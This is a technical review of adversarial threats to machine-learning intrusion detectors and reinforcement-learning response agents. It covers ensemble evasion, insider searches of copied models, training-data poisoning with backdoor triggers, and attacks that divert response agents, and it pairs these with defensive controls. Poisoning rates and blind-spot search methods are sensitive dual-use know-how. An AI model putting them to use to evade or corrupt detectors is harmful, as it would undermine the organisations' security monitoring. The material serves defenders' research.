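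Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) studied combined detectors in security in *CARE*, which covers 12 detectors, 15 attacks and 8 defences. They built an ensemble of neural networks, one of trees, and a mixed one. On the intrusion dataset CIC-IDS2017, one of five they used, an attack that needs only the target's yes-or-no verdicts evaded the tree ensemble with 99.7 percent of its altered samples, the mixed ensemble with 96.6 percent and the neural ensemble with 65.6 percent. Another attack succeeded 51 percent of the time against the tree ensemble, but 14 percent against a random forest alone and 22 percent against boosted trees alone.

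The adaptive attacker combines several attack methods and adjusts the mixture according to what works on the target. It succeeded more than half the time against every ensemble, which is solid evidence that combining models doesn't guarantee robustness. A separate test that relied on transfer from substitute models is a better guide to an outsider's chances against a NIDS that gives no feedback. In that test, averaging the changes computed on the substitutes evaded the tree and mixed ensembles about 60 percent of the time, and the neural ensemble less than 10 percent.

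Zhang and colleagues also tested adversarial training. Two older versions that train on several attack methods stopped only 4.9 and 3.9 percent of adaptive attempts on the intrusion data, while the researchers' own version stopped 98.2 percent. Against each version, the adaptive attacker succeeded exactly as often as the best single method. The older versions resisted five methods but failed against the sixth, so the attacker only had to find that one. The 98.2 percent figure covers only methods that the researchers had available for training, and a new method could succeed much more often.

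Alatawi's best defence, an adversarially trained ensemble, has the same limitation. Its training data included altered flows from all eight attack methods, made with the same surrogate. The ensemble let through none of the altered flows from seven methods and 27 percent from the eighth, an average of 3 percent. All its members are LightGBM models, so differences between them contribute little to its performance. A single adversarially trained LightGBM model reached 0.95 on Alatawi's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both accurate detection and resistance to evasion, and the ensemble reached 0.98.

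There is also some evidence that adversarial training can make tree models easier to evade. *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, reports this result from formal checks of every permitted change. A model can learn to recognise the altered examples it has seen while becoming weaker against similar ones. Adversarial training may work better when applied to the ensemble as a whole. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020) cites an experiment in which this was more effective than combining models that had each been trained separately.

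### The 4.2 percent result

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, report a much more encouraging result for a defence with six member models and several stages of checking. For an attacker with full knowledge of the design, they measured an attack success rate of 4.2 percent with the more successful of the two adaptive attacks they tried.

The result doesn't show that the extra stages help. Under the same attack, a plain vote of the six models was 95.8 percent accurate, an error rate of exactly 4.2 percent. The full system was 94.4 percent accurate, an error rate of 5.6 percent. The other adaptive attack shows the same pattern, so the published success rates seem to describe the plain ensemble.

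The attacks were also weak, as both were meant to lower the system's suspicion score and neither did. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that two variants are no guarantee. On a second dataset, UNSW-NB15, the system and the plain ensemble both had about 53 percent accuracy under attack. A team could reasonably conclude that these two attacks don't work well, but it would need to test the system against a stronger attack to learn whether the defence is effective.

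### Disagreement as a warning

When an altered flow fools some detectors in an ensemble but not others, their disagreement is a clue to possible evasion. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, proposed treating an ensemble's verdict as unreliable when enough of its members disagree. Models have to extrapolate when an input differs greatly from their training data, and different models are likely to extrapolate differently. The clue should be weaker when the attacker closely imitates ordinary traffic, because the models then extrapolate less.

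When three detectors each vote yes or no, a majority vote that also flags every disagreement gives analysts the same flows to review as a rule that alerts when any detector does. The majority vote raises an alert when two or three detectors classify a flow as an attack, and the flag adds the flows that only one does. Analysts can review the majority alerts first and the flows flagged by a single detector later.

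Scores contain more information than votes. Olukola and Rahimi measure disagreement as

D(x) = (1/C) Σ Var(p₁ᶜ, …, pₙᶜ)

where pᵢᶜ is the probability that model i gives to class c for input x, and the sum runs over all C classes. With two classes, attack probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 give D = 0.02, although all three models would vote benign. Identical probabilities give zero.

The method combines disagreement between the models (D) with two other signals: the ensemble's uncertainty and the flow's distance from typical benign traffic. None of the three was much use alone. Their AUCs, each the probability that a random altered flow looks more suspicious than a random unaltered one, ranged from 0.138 to 0.549, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Disagreement was the most useful signal for attacks that follow a model's gradient. It was almost worthless when the attacker shifted every feature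 slightly in the same direction, perhaps because the models' outputs then changed together.

The full system raised the average AUC to 0.942, but with a threshold meant to flag 10 percent of clean flows, its alarm flagged only 2.4 percent of the flows altered by one standard gradient attack and 1.8 percent of those altered by another. Those rates are hard to reconcile with the AUC. A team that tries this approach should ask for detection rates at a false-alarm rate it can tolerate.

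Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani look for signs of evasion without comparing members. Their tool works out in advance where small permitted changes could reverse a tree ensemble's verdict, and flags any flow that falls in or near one of those regions. Analysts see four labels instead of two, because the tool marks each benign or malicious verdict as either ordinary or likely evasion. In four case studies, it detected at least 98 percent of evasion attempts while performing about as well on unaltered traffic. They assume the attacker knows the type of model and its features.

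An attacker who knows that the defender watches for disagreement has to make all the models classify the traffic as benign. That is at least as hard as evading a system that alerts when any one model does, and each extra model may rule out changes that would otherwise have worked. The attacker needs either a good imitation of each model or a change general enough to lower every score. The attacker could also send harmless traffic that makes the models disagree until analysts stop reading the warnings. Grouping warnings by source would limit the damage, and the team shouldn't let software raise the disagreement threshold automatically when warnings become frequent.

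### What real diversity requires

In the intrusion tests by Alatawi, by Zhang and colleagues, and by Olukola and Rahimi, the members of each ensemble were trained on the same flow records. The results are therefore evidence against relying on a mixture of algorithms, but they don't show how an ensemble would perform if its members used different kinds of data.

Combining detectors should make evasion harder when they use different data sources, features or vantage points. Slowing a file copy might fool every model at the border router, but the workstation's own logs could still reveal it. So could a different feature of the same traffic, such as the total bytes each machine sends per day. A sensor inside the network might also have detected the intruder reaching the workstation before any files left.

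The benefit of combining detectors depends on whether one change to an attack can evade two of them at once. The team can estimate this by running altered attacks past all the detectors and counting those that more than one misses. If each of three detectors misses 200 out of 1,000 attacks, and their misses are independent, all three should miss about eight of the same attacks. If they all missed the same 80, that would mean they share a serious weakness, even if their designs look different.

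Buying different products is a cheaper way to get a varied set of detectors than building new ones. *Waste not*, a paper on malware detection, describes this use of off-the-shelf components as well known in security. But two products may compute the same features or learn from the same public data, so the team should still count the attacks that both miss. It should also plan for the extra false alarms and for the work of matching records from different sources to the same event.

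Diversity of this kind helps most against the evasive attacker, who has to find changes that satisfy several detectors while knowing little about any of them. Against a script kiddie, it mainly fills gaps, such as when one set of features misses a tool's slow mode, and a signature may fill the same gap with less work. It does little against an insider who can change the combination rule or the labels that all the detectors learn from. The organisation can get protection against that insider only if it puts different people in charge of the different sources.

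## The insider who can read or change the models

An organisation has to trust some staff with details that an evasive attacker can only guess, and others with the models' training data. Few jobs come with all of this access, so what an insider can do depends mostly on their job.

### Which jobs give which access

Access to a detection system takes four main forms: reading the models' parameters, features and thresholds; reading alerts; writing training data or labels; and changing the models, the combination rule or other settings. A typical organisation might divide them like this:

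| Job | Can normally read | Can normally change | Most useful to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert analyst | Alerts and the traffic behind them | Labels on events | Checking whether an accomplice's traffic raised an alert, or marking it benign |
| Data engineer | Raw traffic, features and the training set | Training records and the code that computes features | Planting records that teach the next model a mistake |
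| Model engineer | Parameters, thresholds and test results | Models, thresholds and the combination rule | Finding a blind spot or creating one |
| Outside auditor | Often everything | Nothing | Finding a blind spot and selling it |
| Vendor employee | The vendor's models, and perhaps customers' alerts | Updates that customers install | Making one change that reaches many organisations |

An analyst who can read alerts can give an outside accomplice the feedback that outsiders normally lack. The accomplice sends several altered versions of an attack, and the analyst looks up which ones raised an alert. If the console also displays scores, the pair can tell whether a change helped even when every version raised an alert. Each attempt still crosses the real network, where another analyst may notice it.

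An insider can do a lot of damage by changing a setting, without knowing any machine learning. Suppose an engineer replaces the majority vote of three models with a rule that all three must flag an attack before the system raises an alert. In the earlier example, where each model independently misses 20 percent of altered attacks, this would raise the ensemble's miss rate from 10.4 percent to 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 percent. False alarms would fall almost to zero, so the engineer could justify the change as a way to relieve overworked analysts.

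### Searching a copied model for a blind spot

The simplest detector to search is one that adds up weighted features, s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and raises an alert when s(x) reaches a threshold τ. Let W be the set of features the attacker can change, and εᵢ the most they can change feature i. The largest possible drop in the score is then

Σ |wᵢ| εᵢ, summed over the features in W.

An insider who can read the weights knows which way to move each feature and whether the possible changes would bring an attack's score below the detection threshold τ. Suppose an attack scores 0.70, τ is 0.50, and the attacker can move two features, with weights of 0.4 and −0.2, by up to 0.4 each. Lowering the first feature and raising the second cuts the score by 0.16 + 0.08, to 0.46. An outsider who guesses wrongly and lowers both only cuts it to 0.62.

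A neural network's gradient shows how small changes to each feature of a given input would affect the score, much as fixed feature weights would. The attacker changes the features slightly to move the score towards benign, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Tree models have no gradient, but an insider can read their thresholds and look for a combination of feature values that leads to a benign verdict. The attacker does all of this on a copy of the model, without sending a packet or raising an alert.

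The insider must still produce real traffic with the chosen features, and faces the same side effects that hinder outsiders. Partial read access also limits the search. An insider who has copied only the boosted trees can know for certain whether a change fools them, but must also fool a second model to win a majority vote, and has to rely on the change transferring to that model.

### Why teams run white-box tests

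A white-box test can be worthwhile even if a team trusts all its engineers. The team already has the models, so it can test them with little effort and without touching the live system. It doesn't have to guess what outsiders know, and the result will still be useful if a model file leaks.

elShehaby and Matrawy give another reason in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*. Although they consider white-box access highly unrealistic, they argue that a defence that works against such a well-informed opponent should be even more useful against a weaker one. Their study is one of two from 2026 that show what these tests measure and how easily readers can misinterpret them.

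The other, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, covers three models and 1.23 million flows from a network of smart devices. The first model is an ordinary neural network with six fully connected layers, although the researchers call it a convolutional network. The second is an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, but here it receives each flow as a single step. The third is a random forest.

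The researchers rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, then limited how far the attacker could change it. The table shows accuracy, in percent, under an attack that takes 40 small steps along the gradient. The forest was tested on flows altered to fool the fully connected network.

| Largest change per feature, in standard deviations | Fully connected network | LSTM | Random forest |
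|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.98 |
| 0.01 | 85.4 | 68.6 | 26.9 |
| 0.05 | 45.3 | 49.0 | 26.6 |
| 0.1 | 28.7 | 29.6 | 28.0 |

Benign flows make up 26.9 percent of the test set. The forest's accuracy under attack is so close to this figure that the forest was probably labelling almost every flow benign.

The researchers first describe these changes as modest adjustments that an attacker could plausibly make to real traffic, but they concede under limitations that the attacks produce "broken network packet samples". The second description is more convincing, because the attack changes even the numerical code for the protocol.

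Timestamps may explain the forest's collapse. If the laboratory ran each kind of attack at a set time, the forest could have learned the schedule, and a small shift in the timestamp would then be enough to cause misclassifications.

elShehaby and Matrawy removed timestamps and flow identifiers before training. They tested about 2,200 neural-network configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with one to five hidden layers and between 12 and 123 input features. Their attack success rate is the share of altered flows that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. It rose with the number of layers and, beyond 30 features, with the number of features. Attacks on the deeper networks also produced confident errors, so a warning based on low confidence would miss many of them.

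The recommended design has one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. With changes of up to 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30 percent of the time against this small network and more than half the time against two deeper ReLU networks, even though the deeper ones had undergone adversarial training.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the deeper networks used all 123 features. In a weighted sum, every extra feature the attacker can change adds to the largest possible drop in the score. A real intruder gains nothing from features outside their control, so removing those wouldn't make evasion harder. Some inputs are yes-or-no markers for categories such as the destination's region, and a small step along the gradient can turn them into fractions that no real flow has. As with the other study, the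 results test the models' mathematics and don't show that an insider could send such traffic.

### When a white-box result is not an upper bound

A detector's vulnerability is the share of attacks for which at least one permitted change evades it. A white-box test can underestimate this share but not overestimate it, because the attack algorithm may fail to find a change that works. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* describes its white-box setting as an upper bound on vulnerability, which would be true only if its algorithm found every evasion that exists. To establish an upper bound, someone has to prove that no permitted change works on the flows for which the algorithm found none, as Zaro's solver did for tree models.

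The low success rate against the small ReLU network may partly reflect a weak attack. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's robustness to gradient masking. Its derivative is zero for negative inputs, so the algorithm loses the information it uses to choose a change. But an effective change may still exist, and an attacker might find it by random search, or by attacking a similar network with a smoother activation function and using the same change against the ReLU network. The three gradient-based methods succeeded less than 30 percent of the time, but a better method could do much more damage.

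The random forest in the other study was not tested against a white-box attack. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 26.6 to 28.0 percent, when the limit on changes doubled from 0.05 to 0.1. A perfect attack could never do worse with a higher limit, because all the smaller changes would still be available. The researchers also report scores named after CLEVER, a method for estimating the smallest change that would fool a model. They calculated these scores as the average distance between flows of the same class, without using the model, so the scores can't measure how much change would fool it.

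A test that allows impossible flows exaggerates the danger, while one that lets each feature change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation can understate it, because it leaves out an intruder who spreads a file copy over a whole night. The same test can make both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

A team can check whether its attack is too weak by adding a search that uses no gradients and by trying flows altered to fool similar models. It should also raise the limit on how much the attacker can change until nearly every attack succeeds. If success stays low when the attacker can change almost everything, the attack algorithm is probably at fault. The attack should target the whole system, including the threshold and the rule for combining model outputs, as adaptive tests of ensembles do.

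### Poisoning the training data

Someone with write access can create a blind spot instead of searching for one. The crudest way is to relabel attacks as benign, but this may take a lot of labels. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), relabelling 5 or 10 percent of the attack samples did not cause the model to miss any attacks. At 15 percent (170 of 1,134 labels), it missed 38.7 percent of them. The model was a small experimental classifier designed for a quantum computer, and other detectors will start to fail at different percentages, but the result shows that a model can tolerate some wrong labels and then fail suddenly when more are added.

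In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) poisoned three datasets of traffic from connected devices in four ways. Relabelling did the most harm, lowering accuracy by up to 40 percent. A loss of that size would be obvious in any routine test, so relabelling suits a saboteur better than someone who wants to stay hidden. Random forests and boosted trees held up better than neural networks and logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum.

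Backdoor poisoning is much harder to detect. Ordinary tests don't reveal it because the planted pattern, or trigger, rarely occurs in ordinary traffic. A few poisoned records can be enough to create the backdoor, since hardly any others contradict them. When an attacker relabels ordinary attacks instead, the correct labels on similar flows counteract the wrong ones.

An attacker may be able to poison a model without changing any labels. Severi, Boboila and colleagues assumed in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) that the attacker could add connections to benign traffic but couldn't alter labels or remove anything. They tested the attack on recordings of a botnet in a university network, where each data point summarised 30 seconds of one machine's connections. Tampering with 0.1 percent of the training points made boosted trees classify up to 70 percent of malicious points with the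 trigger as benign. Tampering with 1 percent raised this to 95 percent. These rates count only malicious points that a model trained on untampered data had classified correctly. F1 on ordinary traffic fell by less than 0.04 on average.

Neural networks generally resisted tampering better, and the choice of features made a large difference. When an autoencoder generated the features, tampering with 1 percent of the data let through only 6.6 percent of the malicious points, and tampering with 10 percent let through 63.4 percent.

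Severi and colleagues' attacker needs some labelled traffic similar to the victim's, but no access to the model. Choosing the trigger with a simple decision tree trained on that traffic worked about as well, on average, as choosing it by querying the target model. An outsider could therefore attempt the attack from a compromised machine inside the network. A data engineer has a much better chance of success, because they can write records straight into the training set and check that the records are still there when the model is retrained.

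Newer work suggests that an insider who can edit records directly needs to change far fewer of them. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset and trained a neural network with five hidden layers on the altered data. The table gives their figures for password-guessing attacks, before and after an attempt to repair the network. The second column converts each share into a number of records, assuming a training set as large as one day's traffic on the example network.

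| Share of training data altered | Records out of 10 million | Attacks with the trigger that succeeded | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 200 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 100% | 1% |

In this test, a share of 0.001 percent let through only 28 percent of attacks, although Spelter and colleagues' abstract presents that share as enough for a high success rate. Their claim holds up better for triggers that combine two features. With two packet-rate features, average success was close to 100 percent even at the lowest shares they tested. Timing features made the best single triggers. Accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed.

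These experiments edited flow records, so they show what a model can learn from tampered data but not how easily an intruder could reproduce the trigger in packets. Timing is probably the easiest trigger to reproduce, since a program only has to pause between packets. Severi and colleagues built their triggers from real connections, so their higher poisoning rates are a more reliable guide to what an attacker who can only send traffic would need.

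### Finding and removing a hidden trigger

Standard anomaly detection was of little use against Severi and colleagues' attack. They trained a detector on clean data and used it to look for the poisoned points. Its combined score for precision and recall stayed below 0.1, where 1 is perfect.

Spelter and colleagues instead looked for the trigger in the trained model. For each feature, they measured how small a change would make most attacks pass as benign. This wasn't enough by itself, because clean models are also very sensitive to some features. One feature they had tampered with ranked only 21st. They then trained another model of the same design on a small set of trusted data, ran the same search on both models, and ranked the features by how much the results differed. In the three cases they describe, the tampered feature came first twice and second once.

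Disabling the neurons that reacted most strongly to the trigger and retraining the rest on clean data nearly always repaired the network. But when 0.005 percent of the data had been altered, 26 percent of attacks with the trigger still passed. The team should therefore test a repaired model again before trusting it.

Both the search and the repair depend on data that the insider couldn't have altered. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) notes that backdoor detection has theoretical limits, which is why some researchers try to weaken backdoors without finding them first. Preventing tampering is safer than relying on a later search.

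### Why not just switch the detector off?

Someone who controls the detector could disable it, which is much easier than planting a trigger. Apruzzese and colleagues leave direct tampering with the NIDS out of their threat model for much the same reason. On that view, a team that studies poisoning is preparing for an insider who uses a harder method than necessary.

Many insiders can influence a detector without being able to disable it. An analyst who can label data, for example, usually has no control over the server. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin et al., 2026) tests an attacker with this kind of partial access. The detector keeps a sample of old flows and mixes them with new data each time it learns another type of attack. The attacker can alter the stored flows but can't read or change the model.

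When Ariffin et al. gave every stored flow a wrong label, accuracy fell from 99.95 to 0.53 percent. This is much like switching the detector off, and anyone tracking its accuracy would notice. When they planted a trigger in the packet timings instead, accuracy stayed above 97 percent. In six of nine measurements, at least 95 percent of the attacks with the trigger passed as benign. The other three measurements came out above 100 percent, which is impossible. Even the six plausible figures are approximate, because the researchers estimated success indirectly, by comparing the errors of a poisoned model and a clean one.

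An insider who wants to keep their job also needs an innocent explanation. Stopping a server sets off alarms, and the logs record which account did it. But a wrong label looks like a mistake, and a higher threshold looks like routine tuning. A hidden trigger affects only the inputs that contain it, so the detector still catches other intruders and colleagues have no reason to investigate.

Poisoned records can also affect every model trained on them, even after the insider who planted them has left, whereas colleagues will restart a disabled detector as soon as they notice. The poisoning may stop working if the team discards old records or switches to features that the trigger doesn't affect.

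Still, the objection is right about some insiders. An administrator who plans to copy files once and resign the next day has no reason to poison a training set, because adding the outside server to a list of trusted addresses would be quicker and more reliable. A defender should guard against both methods, and can start with the configuration because it is easier to check. Anyone who reads it can spot the added address, whereas nobody can find a trigger by reading a neural network's weights.

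A case at the security company CrowdStrike shows how limited an insider's known access can be. In November 2025, the hacking group Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters published images of the company's internal dashboards, one of which included a link to a staff login panel. According to Arghire's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*, the group claimed to have broken in through one of CrowdStrike's suppliers. CrowdStrike replied that an insider had shared pictures of his screen and that it had dismissed him the month before. The company denied that its systems had been compromised, and *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers* (Paganini, 2025) reports that it also denied any exposure of customer data.

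Accounts of the insider differ. The hackers reportedly claimed to have paid him $25,000 for data, access to the company's systems and authentication cookies, which can let someone else take over a logged-in session. CrowdStrike's account includes only the pictures. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls him an employee, but Arghire reports that he could have been a contractor, consultant or business partner.

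The case is evidence that criminals seek out people with inside access, even at a security company. It is not an example of model tampering, because none of these accounts mentions detection models, training data or thresholds. Pictures of a dashboard could still help an evasive attacker if they showed which activity had raised alerts.

### The required response to read access

The organisation should first decide who needs to read what, following the principle of least privilege. Analysts have to see the traffic behind an alert, but can usually do without exact scores and thresholds. Model engineers need to test the models, which they can do on a controlled server without downloading the files. Engineers' development copies should be restricted too, because they may have the same parameters as the production models.

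If the organisation hides so much that analysts can't see why a model raised an alert, they will take longer to check it and may trust the system less. The organisation could show the features that contributed most to an alert without showing how far the alert's score was above the threshold. A patient insider could still learn a lot by collecting these explanations, so the console should limit bulk searches and exports.

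Logs should record who opens or copies a model, because an insider can then search it for blind spots on a computer the organisation may not control. They should also record which dashboards each account views. Download logs would not catch someone photographing a screen, but viewing records can help narrow down who could have taken a leaked photo. Someone other than the model engineers should keep these logs.

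If a model leaks, the team should replace it. Retraining the same design on the same data may not be enough, since altered flows that fool one model often fool similar ones. The team should consider changing some of the features as well. It can then use the exposed model to generate altered attacks and check how many also fool the replacement. If most do, the leak is still useful to the attacker.

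Independent detection, such as the file-access records recommended against the evasive attacker, also protects against the insider. It protects less if the engineer who can read the models can also read and change the rules for those records.

### The required response to write access

Controls on write access should start with the training data. For each record, the team should note which sensor captured the traffic, who labelled it and who changed it later. It should also keep a copy of the original traffic that the people who prepare the training set cannot alter. Anyone who suspects tampering can then recompute the features from that copy and compare them with those in the training set. Ariffin et al. recommend similar measures for stored examples, including protection against unauthorised changes and regular checks of labels and features.

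Random checks are unlikely to find a small amount of poison. If 500 of 10 million records are bad, a reviewer who examines 1,000 at random has about a 5 percent chance of seeing at least one. Reviewing changes to labels works much better. If analysts changed 5,000 labels from malicious to benign, and 500 of those changes were dishonest, a random sample of 50 changes would have about a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one dishonest change. The reviewer must still recognise the false label. If the attacker planted a trigger in records that were already benign, there is no false label to find, and only a comparison with the original traffic would reveal the tampering.

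Provenance records also let the team retrain the model without one person's contributions. If the new model catches attacks that the old one missed, the excluded data deserves a closer look. Automatic cleaning is less precise. Severi and colleagues cite malware-detection research in which attempts to remove suspected poison could also discard many benign samples.

The team can protect approved models with digital signatures. The server checks the signature before loading a model and rejects any file that someone has altered since approval. The signature should also cover the thresholds, the combination rule and the code that computes features. But a signature proves only that the file hasn't changed, so a model trained on poisoned data can still have a valid one. The person who trains the model should not hold the signing key.

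A second person should approve new models, changes to settings and any bulk relabelling. Approval does little good if the reviewer sees only a description written by the person who wants the change. For example, before approving a new threshold, the reviewer should see which of last month's confirmed attacks would no longer raise an alert. The same check would have exposed the engineer who required all three models to agree. Two insiders who work together can still get around this control, which is one reason to rotate reviewers.

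Someone outside the training team should keep a held-out test set that the models never train on. The results should cover each type of attack separately. In Ariffin et al.'s experiment, the most extensive trigger lowered overall accuracy from 99.95 to 97.76 percent, but the average F1 across classes fell much further, from 99.57 to 89.33 percent. Lighter tampering had a smaller effect, and a careful attacker might cause no visible drop. For important models, the team should therefore also run a trigger search like Spelter and colleagues', with a comparison model trained on protected data.

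The team must be able to restore an earlier model, its settings and its training data together. If it restores only the model, the next retraining will use the poisoned data again. An insider can plant that data months before exploiting it, so even the most recent backup may be affected. Provenance records help the team find the last clean version. An older model may miss recent attacks, so the team should add signatures and closer human review while it trains a replacement.

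## How the profiles change when the target is a reinforcement-learning agent

Some researchers use reinforcement learning to train a detector that only labels traffic, and the attacker profiles for it stay close to those for any other detection model. Others train a response agent, whose actions change the network. An attacker can try to turn those actions against the organisation, so the profiles for response agents need rewriting.

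Response agents are still mostly a research subject. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of none in production that was trained with reinforcement learning. Companies instead automate responses with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a particular signature fires. Almost all the evidence on learned response agents comes from simulators and small test networks.

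### A detector trained by reward

In *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk (2024) trained agents that only label traffic. At each step, the agent labels one record, drawn at random from a dataset, as benign or malicious. The reward is +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. If the record is malicious with probability p, the expected reward is 2p − 1 for the label "malicious" and 1 − 2p for "benign", so the agent does best by choosing the more likely label, as an ordinary classifier does.

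The label the agent assigns doesn't affect which record comes next, so the agent has nothing to plan. In *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) count this kind of independence among the signs that researchers have modelled a task wrongly. They found modelling errors, some minor, in 23 of the papers.

Merzouk tested reinforcement-learning agents in 240 configurations, combining five learning algorithms, four neural network depths and four widths on each of three datasets. Each configuration had 70 training runs. Merzouk then used two gradient-based attacks to alter malicious records so that the agents would label them benign. Neural network size strongly affected robustness, which Merzouk links to underfitting in some networks and overfitting in others. Records altered to fool one agent could also fool agents trained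 with different algorithms.

Real agents could be less robust than these 2024 experiments suggest, because a better attack algorithm might find changes that the two tested algorithms missed. The same limit applies to the white-box tests discussed earlier. Merzouk argues that real agents can only be more robust because the attacker in the experiments could change every feature, but that doesn't follow.

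A team can reuse its existing attacker profiles for a reinforcement-learning detector, but the insider's control field needs to include the reward values. An insider who makes the penalty for a false alarm ten times the penalty for a miss trains the detector to raise fewer alerts.

### Four ways into the loop

A response agent works in a loop. At step t the network is in a state sₜ, which includes facts the agent cannot see, such as which machines an intruder controls. Sensors give the agent an observation oₜ, and its policy picks an action aₜ. The agent receives a reward rₜ, and the network moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ that depends on both sₜ and aₜ. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward over an episode (one simulated attack from start to finish):

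r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines four points in this loop where an attacker can interfere, listed below with network examples.

| Attack on | What the attacker changes | Example | Effect on the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The network itself | Running a real port scan from a captured machine | Direct |
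| Observation | What the agent receives from the sensors | Deleting a workstation's alerts before the agent reads them | Only if the agent acts differently as a result |
| Action | The command on its way to the network | Redirecting an isolation order to a healthy server | Direct |
| Reward | The score the agent receives | Recording a needless isolation as free | None if the policy is fixed; a learning agent may act differently later |

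Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add the policy itself as a target.

Every intruder changes the state, because breaking into a machine changes the network. This becomes an attack on the agent when the intruder acts to influence it, for example by scanning from one machine to draw attention away from another. The other channels mostly require inside access, though an intruder with full control of a workstation may be able to suppress that machine's own logs.

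Because a response agent's actions change what it observes next, one mistake can affect every later step. In CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used simulation of an enterprise network under attack, restoring a machine takes five steps, and the agent cannot start anything else until it has finished. If a false clue makes it restore a healthy machine, the intruder has five steps to take over another one. The agent then has a harder problem, perhaps one it rarely met in training. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning in general, attributes the decline in an agent's guaranteed performance under altered observations to errors that accumulate from step to step.

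In theory, the attacker has the easier problem. McMahan and colleagues proved that an attacker can compute the best attack on a fixed policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the environment and the policy. Finding the best defence is NP-hard in general when the attacker can alter observations, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

The practical advantage is much smaller, because the attacker in this proof sees the true state, the observation, the action and the reward at every step, which no outsider does. The size of the environment also includes every possible state. A network of 100 machines and 172 links, where each machine is either compromised or not and each link is either up or down, has 2²⁷² states, so a real attacker has to use an approximation.

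### A small suspicion can be enough

Suppose that isolating a machine means losing 5 units of work and missing an intrusion means losing 100. A one-step agent, which ignores later consequences, compares 5 with 100p, where p is the probability that the machine is infected. It isolates the machine when p is above 5 percent.

An attacker who makes ten clean machines look 6 percent likely to be infected causes ten isolations, a needless loss of 50 units. The agent isolates each machine despite estimating a 94 percent chance that it is clean, because if that estimate were right, isolation would still save 1 unit on average. The attacker exploits this sensible rule by falsifying the evidence behind the estimate.

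A detector that raises an alert at 50 percent would ignore all ten machines. The agent's 5 percent threshold makes it easier to cause needless disruption but harder to hide, because an intruder has to keep the estimate for an infected machine below 5 percent. An agent that plans several steps ahead will also consider how long the isolation lasts and where the intruder could go next. Its threshold will differ from 5 percent and may change during an attack, but an attacker can still try to push the estimates for machines across it.

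The goal field therefore needs new entries for disruption, in which the agent does the damage, and diversion, in which the agent works on the wrong machine while the intruder advances elsewhere.

In *The Art of Digital Deception*, Meijer (2024) tried out reward settings for a simulated attacker whose intended target was a critical server. The attacker often broke into the same machine repeatedly, and the response agent restored it every time, so the attacker collected rewards without getting any closer to the server. Meijer compared this to a denial-of-service attack on the machine and changed the rewards to discourage it, although a real attacker might be quite satisfied with the disruption.

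### The three profiles rewritten

| Field | Scripted intruder | Adaptive opponent | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Take over or damage machines; no goal concerning the agent | Divert or delay the agent, or make it disrupt healthy machines | Corrupt or copy the policy, often to help an accomplice |
| Knowledge | None of the policy; may know the network's layout | Some of the agent's past actions; perhaps a copy of the agent | The policy, reward function, simulator or training data, depending on the job |
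| Control | Intrusion steps that follow fixed rules | The same steps, chosen for their effect on the agent | Observations, rewards, simulator code or the policy file |
| Budget | No learning between attempts | A few live attempts, or millions of practice steps on a copy | Months of ordinary access |
| Required response | Contain known attack sequences reliably | Limit the agent's actions, require approval for costly ones, and train and test against opponents that adapt | Protect the training environment and check observations and rewards |

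The scripted intruder replaces the script kiddie, and the adaptive opponent replaces the evasive attacker. The adaptive opponent usually gets more feedback than the evasive attacker, because an intruder who loses a connection to a captured machine can guess that the agent has isolated or restored it. The guess may be wrong, since the machine may have crashed, and the intruder can lose a foothold with each test of the agent's behaviour.

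### Scripted intruders

Most researchers train and test response agents against scripted attackers. The two in Meijer's tests come from an earlier CAGE challenge, which used a network of 13 machines. One starts with the layout and heads straight for the critical server, while the other explores each part of the network on the way. A script can therefore include detailed information about the network, but it cannot adapt its behaviour to the agent.

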